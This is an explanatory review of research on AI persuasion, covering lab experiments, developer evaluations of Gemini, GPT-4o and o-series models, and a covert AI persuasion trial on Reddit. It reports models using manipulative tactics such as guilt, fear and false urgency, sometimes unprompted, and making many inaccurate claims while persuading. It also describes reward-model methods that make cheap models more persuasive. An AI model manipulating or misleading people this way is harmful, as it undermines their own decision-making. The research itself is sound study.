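# Do laboratory tests of AI persuasion predict harm from persuasion optimised in the real world?

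## What a persuasion test measures, and what predicting harm would take

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe or do. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write and converse from enormous quantities of text. Fraudsters, political campaigns, governments, or the companies that run the chatbots could use them to persuade. Most of what researchers know about how well AI persuades comes from laboratory evaluations, which are controlled tests in which researchers recruit people and assign them a persuasive message or conversation. These tests usually take place on a web page, and they include online survey experiments. Field evidence, which measures persuasion among people in their ordinary setting, is much scarcer.

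Laboratory results and results from everyday use do not seem to agree at the moment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems shifted people's political views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reported that a chatbot that worked its arguments into people's everyday use for eight weeks had about a tenth of the effect of a single laboratory-style conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concludes that persuasion in a study does not translate into persuasion in the world. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because the two results measure different quantities and may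 both be correct.

### The standard test

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues follows the usual pattern, so one participant's path through it will do for most of the others.

A participant signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and earns about £12 an hour. She answers three questions about how much she agrees with a policy proposal, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers average her answers. Software then assigns her at random to a partner. In the persuasion groups, the partner is an AI or a human who tries to persuade her to support the proposal. In the control group, an AI chats with her about a neutral, non-political topic. She can end the conversation after two exchanges, and it stops at ten at the latest. The median persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards she answers the same three questions again.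 The effect is the average final rating in the persuasion group minus the average final rating in the control group, adjusted statistically for participants' initial ratings.

A persuasion test needs a control group even when everyone has given a "before" rating, because ratings can change for reasons other than the conversation. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and some guess at what the researchers hope to see. The control group's ratings drift too, and subtracting their change removes whatever drift the groups share. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the remaining difference is due to the conversation, apart from chance variation.

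It also follows that an effect is always relative to a particular alternative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group cards with one-sided arguments. Their results therefore measure how much more a chatbot persuades people than the cards do, which is a harder test than comparing it with small talk. The cards worked unusually well in the health part of the study, which may partly explain why the AI looked weak there.

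The units also need care. A percentage point (pp) is the difference between two percentages, so a rise in support from 10% to 15% is 5 pp. On a 0–100 agreement scale, a 10 pp effect means only that the average rating was ten points higher, which could happen if everyone moved ten points or if a few people moved much further. Other studies use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are, because it allows comparison between scales. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the single laboratory-style conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, or about half a point on a five-point scale. When they instead counted the share of people who took the chatbot's side on one of their questions, the same conversation raised it by 21 pp. The eight weeks of covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD, or 1 pp with a margin of error that includes zero. The effect of the single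 conversation was therefore about ten times as large in SDs and about twenty times as large in percentage points. The tenfold figure is safer because reducing a five-point answer to yes or no discards information.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Randomisation shows whether the conversation changed the answers of the people in the study. External validity concerns whether the result holds anywhere else. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) quotes two definitions of it. Campbell and Stanley, in 1963, asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. Manski's much stricter definition, from 2007, requires the outcomes in the treated group to have the same distribution as they would in an actual programme.

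A persuasion test could fail to generalise in any of the ways Campbell and Stanley list. Its population is people who chose to do paid surveys. Its setting removes most of the usual distractions, and participants are paid to stay. The treatment is a long argument on a single topic, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use might offer a sentence or two in a conversation about something else. The test usually measures opinions, although people usually worry about actions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a difficulty specific to this field: the treatment keeps changing, so a finding about one version of a model may not transfer to the next.

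None of this shows whether persuasion tests overstate or understate the danger, and Velez and colleagues give reasons why they might do either. Survey experiments may overstate it because few people bring up any given political topic with a chatbot in ordinary life, and a chatbot that keeps raising the topic unprompted may put users off. They may understate it because participants have a single conversation with a chatbot that doesn't know them, whereas a real assistant may know its user well and have weeks to persuade them.

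### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

In the broad sense, persuasion is any influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate.

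Manipulation is easier to define than to identify in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client then exercises more, a before-and-after measurement shows that the coaching succeeded but not which tactic worked. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", although they set out to study manipulation.

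Harm is distinct from persuasion. On many accounts, manipulation wrongs a person whether or not it works, because it fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Even honest persuasion can cause it, as when someone gives you excellent reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and neither of you knows that the child is allergic to it. People also often want to be persuaded, which is partly why they pay for a weight-management programme. When the AI in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues persuaded participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, it showed considerable persuasive power but, as far as anyone can tell, did no harm.

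Researchers cannot ethically cause real harm in order to measure it, so they use stand-ins. Akbulut and colleagues invented investment funds and food supplements for their participants to choose between, and let them stake a small bonus on the choice. This kind of test can show that a chatbot moves people towards a riskier option, but by design it does not measure how much they would lose if the option were real.

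### From a measured effect to expected harm

Suppose that someone uses AI to push people towards a harmful act, such as sending money to a fraudster. The harm to expect is

expected harm = *N* × average of (*r* × *d* × *L*)

Here *N* is the number of people contacted. For each of them, *r* is the chance that they receive the message and engage with it, *d* is the rise in their chance of committing the harmful act if they engage, and *L* is the loss if they commit it. The average covers everyone contacted, including the many who never open the message.

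The most similar published model is in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). It treats political persuasion as depending on exposure to a message and the message's impact on those exposed, drawing on the political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters have to receive a message before accepting it. The formula above adds the loss and lets all three quantities differ from person to person.

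A large laboratory effect can become very small per person contacted, yet still add up to a lot of harm when messages are cheap to send. Suppose a conversation raises the chance of the harmful act by 10 percentage points, and 2% of the people contacted engage. The effect per person contacted is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 percentage points. If the fraudster contacts a million people, 20,000 engage and 2,000 of them do something they would not otherwise have done. If each of those 2,000 loses £500, the total loss is £1 million.

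Real engagement can be lower than 2%. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. It reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, so *r* was a little under 0.9% even with the offer of payment. They then assumed that each conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 pp, as in their survey experiment, and estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 pp per person reached.

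Because *d* is a *rise*, a victim who would have sent the money anyway adds nothing to it. If an AI message replaces a human one that would have worked nearly as well, only the difference counts. *L* is easy to express for fraud, where it is an amount of money, but it is contentious whether a changed vote is a loss at all. The formula also leaves out some things, including process harm and any effect a persuaded person later has on friends and neighbours.

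The laboratory test holds *r* near 1. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who dropped out before the conversation or failed an engagement check, and at most 5% of those who remained left without giving a final answer. This is sensible for finding out how persuasive a conversation is, but the result therefore provides no information about *r*. The test measures an average *d* for paid recruits, or more often an attitude in place of *d*. An attitude is not a safe substitute. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) starts from research in other fields in which effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour do not always correspond.

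A persuader who selects whom to approach makes *r*, *d* and *L* positively correlated, because the people worth approaching are those for whom all three are high. The average of their product is then higher than the product of their averages. A persuader who optimises, by revising messages according to who responds, raises all three over time.

### Three things "predict" can mean

In the most demanding sense, predicting harm means estimating how many people will lose how much. That estimate depends partly on the effect measured in the laboratory, but how much of that effect would remain in the real world is very uncertain. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect in their survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was about 14%, and answers ranged from 1%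 to 60%. Since specialists differ by a factor of sixty about something as familiar as a video advertisement, we should not expect a survey result to predict the size of the harm from a newer technology.

A test that gets the size of effects badly wrong might still correctly rank which models or techniques are more dangerous. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used experiments to rank models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They compared seven leading models on 19,145 participants and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. A ranking carries over to the real world if effects shrink by roughly the same proportion for every model or technique, but they may not. Suppose one technique moves people by 12 pp but only 1% of them will sit through it, while another moves them by 4 pp and 5% will. The weaker technique then has the larger effect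 per person contacted (0.2 pp against 0.12 pp). This could happen in practice, since Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found long, information-dense conversations the most effective and doubted whether people would put up with them outside a survey.

A ranking of models by danger also depends on whether the test counts manipulative tactics or measures changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of a model's replies when they told it to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. In the policy conversations where they counted these tactics, the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

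A weaker claim than a ranking is that an effect has the same direction in the laboratory and the real world. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) summarises a framework by Egami and Hartman that separates generalising the size of an effect from generalising only its sign. For AI persuasion, the sign is probably the least important concern, because a chatbot that moves people in the direction it argues could pose a serious danger or a trivial one.

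Laboratory tests give *early warning* if a rise in their results is followed by a rise in harm in the world. They need not predict the size of the harm or give a complete ranking. Repeated tests can pick up changes in the models. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though they believed the two were the same scale. Such a rise is a false alarm if nobody engages with the more persuasive model for long enough to be affected by the difference. Missing a rise in harm seems more worrying. Harm can grow because people spend more time with chatbots, or because fraudsters get better at choosing whom to approach, and a test that holds *r* near 1 and recruits its participants from the same website every year would show no change.

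## What controlled experiments have found about AI persuasion

Probably the largest laboratory evaluation of AI persuasion so far took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults, tested 19 language models and published the results in *Science*. The models tried to persuade participants of one of 707 positions on political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes.

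Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. So the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but a three-point difference is easy to miss without a very large sample.

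### Size, training, prompts and personal data

The *Science* experiments are most useful for separating the factors that might make a chatbot more persuasive. The table shows the persuasive effect without each factor and how much the factor added.

| Change | Effect without it (pp) | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Picking replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
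| Picking replies with a reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computation comes from a trend line through models of very different sizes. The trend was clear among open models to which the researchers had given identical conversational training, but not among models whose final training companies had done in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although those two are considerably larger by outside estimates.

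The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which produced no detectable gain. For the second, they trained a separate model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

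Using a reward model to choose between replies worked well on the two open models. The persuasive effect of the smaller one, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader with little money could therefore get much of the persuasive power of a leading company's model. The gain on commercial models was far smaller, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates what a reward model can do, because theirs only chose between replies written under the same instructions.

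Personal data made surprisingly little difference to persuasion. The researchers put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on personal data, and gave the reward model details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than one point. However, these were all conversations, in which participants tell the chatbot what they think. The result shows that knowing someone in advance adds little when the chatbot can respond to what they say, but it doesn't measure how useful personal data is for deciding whom to contact.

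The instructions given to the model mattered more. The researchers compared eight, including a basic one ("Be as persuasive as you can"), and found that telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judgement and swapping personal stories) did worse than the basic instruction, although both have a good reputation among campaigners.

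The researchers estimate that combining the most effective options would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Under those conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts made it less accurate, with 62% of its claims accurate under that instruction and 78% under the others.

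False claims do not seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, an author of the *Science* paper, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, from the British government institute that helped run the experiments, suggests that persuasive models make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and eventually run out of reliable ones.

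### Candidates in real elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates during their campaigns, because most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about a policy proposal. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland brought the total to more than 6,000 people, according to Polskie Radio.

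The effects in the United States were small. On a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland. Smithsonian Magazine reported an average shift of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. They compared people who had talked with chatbots on opposite sides, so the differences are larger than the effect of either chatbot alone. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. From before the conversation to after it, the pro-Harris chatbot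 raised support for Harris by only 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4.

Familiarity is a plausible reason for the difference between countries, since most Americans already knew a lot about Trump by late 2024. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Its 501 participants shifted by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup, according to a referee's summary in the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025).

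In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so the evidence that facts win votes is less consistent than the Poilievre result alone suggests. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, reports that chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those supporting the opponent in all three countries.

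### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026 to find out whether people could also produce an effect of ten points. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In pooled results from the three experiments on political attitudes, AI shifted people's attitudes by about 13 points.

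Ordinary Prolific workers had an average persuasive effect of 4.7 points. The researchers then held a four-round tournament among 1,154 such workers, and roughly the best tenth later averaged 7.2 points. Nineteen canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, averaged 6.9. The most persuasive group, 56 competitive debaters including four world champions, averaged 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, but their effect was still 4.6 points smaller than the AI's. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

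Forty-three of the debaters came back for another eight hours of coaching. A purpose-built tool let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

Limiting the AI's length and speed narrowed its lead over human debaters much more than coaching the debaters did. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Participants stayed for as many exchanges with the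 limited AI as before, so the drop was not caused by people giving up on the conversation.

This result, the most informative in the study, suggests that AI has an advantage because it writes more, and that it would not beat a good debater at equal length. But the restriction changed length and delay together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The human persuaders also could not paste text or type while they waited for an answer. Some professionals would not face these limits, and a campaign worker with a file of prepared replies might do better.

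In the last experiment, after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. With the AI, more people gave, and those who gave donated larger amounts. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had done well in the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

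The donation was real but very easy to make. Participants gave a reputable charity at most a pound, which they had only just received, and had no form to fill in. The researchers call the stakes low and say that results might differ for large or recurring gifts. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade someone to give up their savings.

### Why older studies found a tie

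Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error running from a small human advantage to a small AI advantage. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so this average describes few of them well.

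Part of the explanation is which models were tested. Hölbling and colleagues searched for studies until May 2025, and the ones they included used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of those studies, Claude was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues returned to that comparison for their 2026 benchmark and found that newer chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, while four newer chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used the older study's estimate of the video's effect. After they adjusted for differences between the samples, that estimate was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

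These figures measure how many people crossed into support, so they are not comparable with the average ratings in the British experiments. A conversation also takes much more of a person's time than a one-minute video. The chatbots may be more effective per person reached, or they may just have had more time to persuade people.

In their second experiment, in November 2025, Chen and colleagues measured effects of 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Google's Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The uncertainty around each figure is large, though the models ranked in the same order on both issues.

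The format of the older studies probably matters as much as the age of the models. Seven of the twelve comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used a single message, and in five of those the message was under 200 words. If AI's advantage lies in how much it can write, a short message removes most of it, and we would expect roughly a tie, based on the results for the slowed-down AI. Hölbling and colleagues found that AI compared better with humans in conversations than in single messages once they also allowed for topic and model. However, I would not rely on that analysis, because it fits several factors to only twelve results and also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

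### Many claims, delivered fast

The leading explanation for these results is that people change their views when they are given many factual claims in a short time. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

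The contest with experts gave stronger support. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

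Additional claims seem to have diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim. That is just over half the rate in the earlier experiments, where conversations contained far fewer claims. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

It is less clear why the number of claims should matter. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. If the second explanation were right, personal data should help a lot, because the model could use it to choose the right argument. In the *Science* experiments it barely helped, although age and party may be poor guides to which argument will work.

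The main evidence against this account is a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which used the same instruction to rely on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it and 20.4 without it. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers had no detectable relationship with attitude change, whereas urging the person to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest. However, the attitude change may have led to the urging, since it makes more sense to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

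Conversation length might explain some of these differences. The chatbots in the second benchmark experiment typically wrote 757 words per conversation, while the unrestricted AI in the contest with experts wrote about 1,900, estimated from its average reply length and number of exchanges. Perhaps the benchmark conversations were too short for enough facts to accumulate. That would explain why the instruction brought no general gain, but not why it made GPT-5 so much less persuasive. None of these studies varied only the number of claims, so the idea that making more claims increases persuasion explains the British results well but remains unproven elsewhere.

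The advantage over human experts also depends on having readers who stay, which a paid study provides. Those 1,900 words take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who closes the window after the first reply has seen less than a sixth of the argument, and someone who skims may have taken in even less.

### What the experiments have in common

All the participants were paid volunteers. In the published reviews of the study by Lin and colleagues, one referee pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that cynicism or reluctance could weaken the effect in a real campaign.

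The main measurements also came right after a single conversation on the issue. Some participants in the contest with experts returned for other sessions, but usually to discuss a different issue. No opponent got to reply before participants gave their answers, whereas in an election an opponent would have that chance before people voted.

All participants knew they were in a study. Those in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia gives as a reason to doubt that the effects would carry over to real politics. The bias could go either way, because a warning may make some people more guarded, while others may try to help by giving the answers they think the researchers want. The wish to help is unlikely to explain all of AI's effect on attitudes, since Hackenburg and colleagues still detected a small part of it months later.

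Finally, the persuaders could not choose their audience. Software picked the people, although the debaters picked the issues. This matters because effects varied widely between people. In the second benchmark experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of the two policies 26.2 points towards support, but moved supporters only 11.8 points towards opposition. Chen and colleagues cannot say whether this difference came from the arguments or the people. Either way, a campaign free to choose its targets would not put equal effort into both groups.

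Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about what their contest implies. Their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a debater or a chatbot. They also point out that the number of people who see a piece of digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is to those who see it.

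## How AI developers test for persuasion and manipulation

Some AI companies run their own persuasion tests before they release a model, and a bad enough result can delay the release or force the company to add safeguards. The tests measure efficacy, propensity or both. Efficacy is how much the model changes what people believe or do. Propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

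### Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health. They recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working sites: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

About a third of the participants read one-sided cards, while the rest had at least five exchanges with the model. In every conversation the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money towards the riskier of two funds. Its instructions also included using manipulative tactics with half of these participants, and not deceiving anyone or making things up with the other half.

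The researchers recorded whether each person's existing opinion had grown stronger or had switched to the model's side. They then offered each person two chances to act, one of which cost money.

| Topic | Action without payment | Action with money | Where the chatbot beat the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition | Give up part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group | Both opinion measures and the petition |
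| Finance | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake a £1 bonus on the chosen funds | Both opinion measures and the stake |
| Health | Ask to see a health adviser | Swap a bonus for a trial of a supplement | Crossing sides, and only with manipulative instructions |

The chatbot affected behaviour on two of the six actions. The petition result is weaker than it looks because participants saw only petitions that matched their final opinion, so a chatbot that changed more opinions also caused more people to see the petition it was promoting. The researchers suggest that, in finance, a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details better than cards did. Someone who understands an investment better might reasonably be more willing to stake a pound on it, so this result does not necessarily reflect manipulation.

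The effects in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants' existing opinions strengthened less, yet they were more likely to take the actions. A company that tested only opinions, or only Western participants, would have missed this.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another AI model read the policy conversations and flag eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. As the first section reported, instructions to manipulate made these tactics far more common but did not make the policy conversations significantly more effective. People changed their opinions less in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that disparaged other people or groups. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are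 only correlations, and the persuading model may have appealed to fear more often when people were already resisting.

Propensity is cheaper to measure because it doesn't require human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 several leading models tried to persuade almost every time the topic was controversial or conspiratorial. This kind of result is useful for judging whether a model will refuse a bad request but, given what Akbulut and colleagues found, it is a poor guide to how many people would change their minds.

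Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their evaluation. It covered only text conversations between one person and one model, and it left out people who use AI to write material for influence campaigns. It also did not test highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people. They list companionship and romance among the settings that future work might cover. Several of these gaps matter for fraud, because fraudsters look for vulnerable people and may spend weeks building a relationship with them. The evaluation is probably a better guide to what happens when an ordinary user asks a chatbot for advice than to fraud.

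### The decision to release the model

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, four months before it announced the full study. For the release decision, it relied on a smaller version of the study with 610 British participants, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures but did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results did not come near its "alert threshold", which is meant to flag a model before it becomes dangerous.

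The report doesn't give that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it. The comparison with the older model is also fairly weak evidence, because at most 421 people talked to each model. With groups of that size, chance can produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome, so the test could have missed a moderate rise in persuasiveness.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even when it was instructed only to help someone reach a decision. This did not count against release, because Google's threshold concerns misuse, which the company assesses mainly by efficacy. Relying on efficacy makes sense for misuse, since a fraudster can instruct a model to manipulate people, but it makes less sense for ordinary users, who could encounter those tactics without anyone having asked for them.

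### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI built its main persuasion test from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

OpenAI collected old posts and the persuasive replies people had written to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators graded the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, giving 3,000 grades in all. OpenAI reports the result as a percentile, which it defines as the chance that a random reply from the model gets a higher grade than a random human reply. A score of 50 therefore means that evaluators rated the model as persuasive as the human writers.

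In September 2024, OpenAI's *o1 System Card* gave GPT-4o a score of 78.1 and the much older GPT-3.5 a 50.2. The December edition put both o1 and a newer version of GPT-4o at roughly 80 to 90. OpenAI called only scores above 95 "superhuman". It rated these models a "medium" persuasion risk, and its rules at the time allowed it to release any model rated medium or below once safeguards were in place.

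The evaluators judged arguments about other people's opinions, so their grades measure how persuasive a reply looks to a bystander, not necessarily whether it changes the mind of the person who wrote the post.

OpenAI also ran tests without human participants. In one, a model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reports that o3-mini, before OpenAI added safety measures, got a payment in 79% of conversations but took only 9% of the money available. Nobody knows how closely GPT-4o's willingness to give money away resembles a person's, so such scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

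### The covert trial on the same forum

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI on the live forum between November 2024 and March 2025, without telling its users. According to the team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software drafted 16 replies to each suitable new post, another AI model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes.

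The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For the generic kind, the AI received only the post. For the personalised kind, it also received another model's guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had won deltas.

Generic replies received a delta 17% of the time and personalised ones 18%, compared with 3% for human replies. The small gap between generic and personalised replies could easily be due to chance, which fits the laboratory finding that personal data adds little to a persuasive conversation. Replies from the specially trained GPT-4o received a delta 9% of the time.

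### Why the two percentiles are not comparable

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) compares GPT-4o's result in OpenAI's test, about the 78th percentile, with that of the live accounts, which reached the 98th. Linch takes the gap as a sign that experiments may not elicit the models' full persuasive ability.

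Both numbers are real, but the second covers replies from a mixture of GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1. The generic replies from this mixture ranked above 98.7% of users. GPT-4o's replies alone ranked above 88.9% of users, but above only 75.4% of experts, meaning users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The percentiles are also based on different comparisons. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team compared the AI with each regular user by the share of their replies that won a delta. Single replies vary a lot, so even a very good writer's reply will often lose to a lucky one from somebody else. Averaging over many replies removes most of that luck, so a consistently good writer ranks much higher.

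A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose grades for AI and human replies follow bell curves of the same width, and an AI reply gets a higher grade than a random human reply 78% of the time. Suppose also that people's average grades are half as spread out as the grades of single replies. The AI's average grade would then be higher than those of between 98% and 99% of people. So the whole jump from 78% to 98% could appear even if the AI were no more persuasive on the live forum than in the test.

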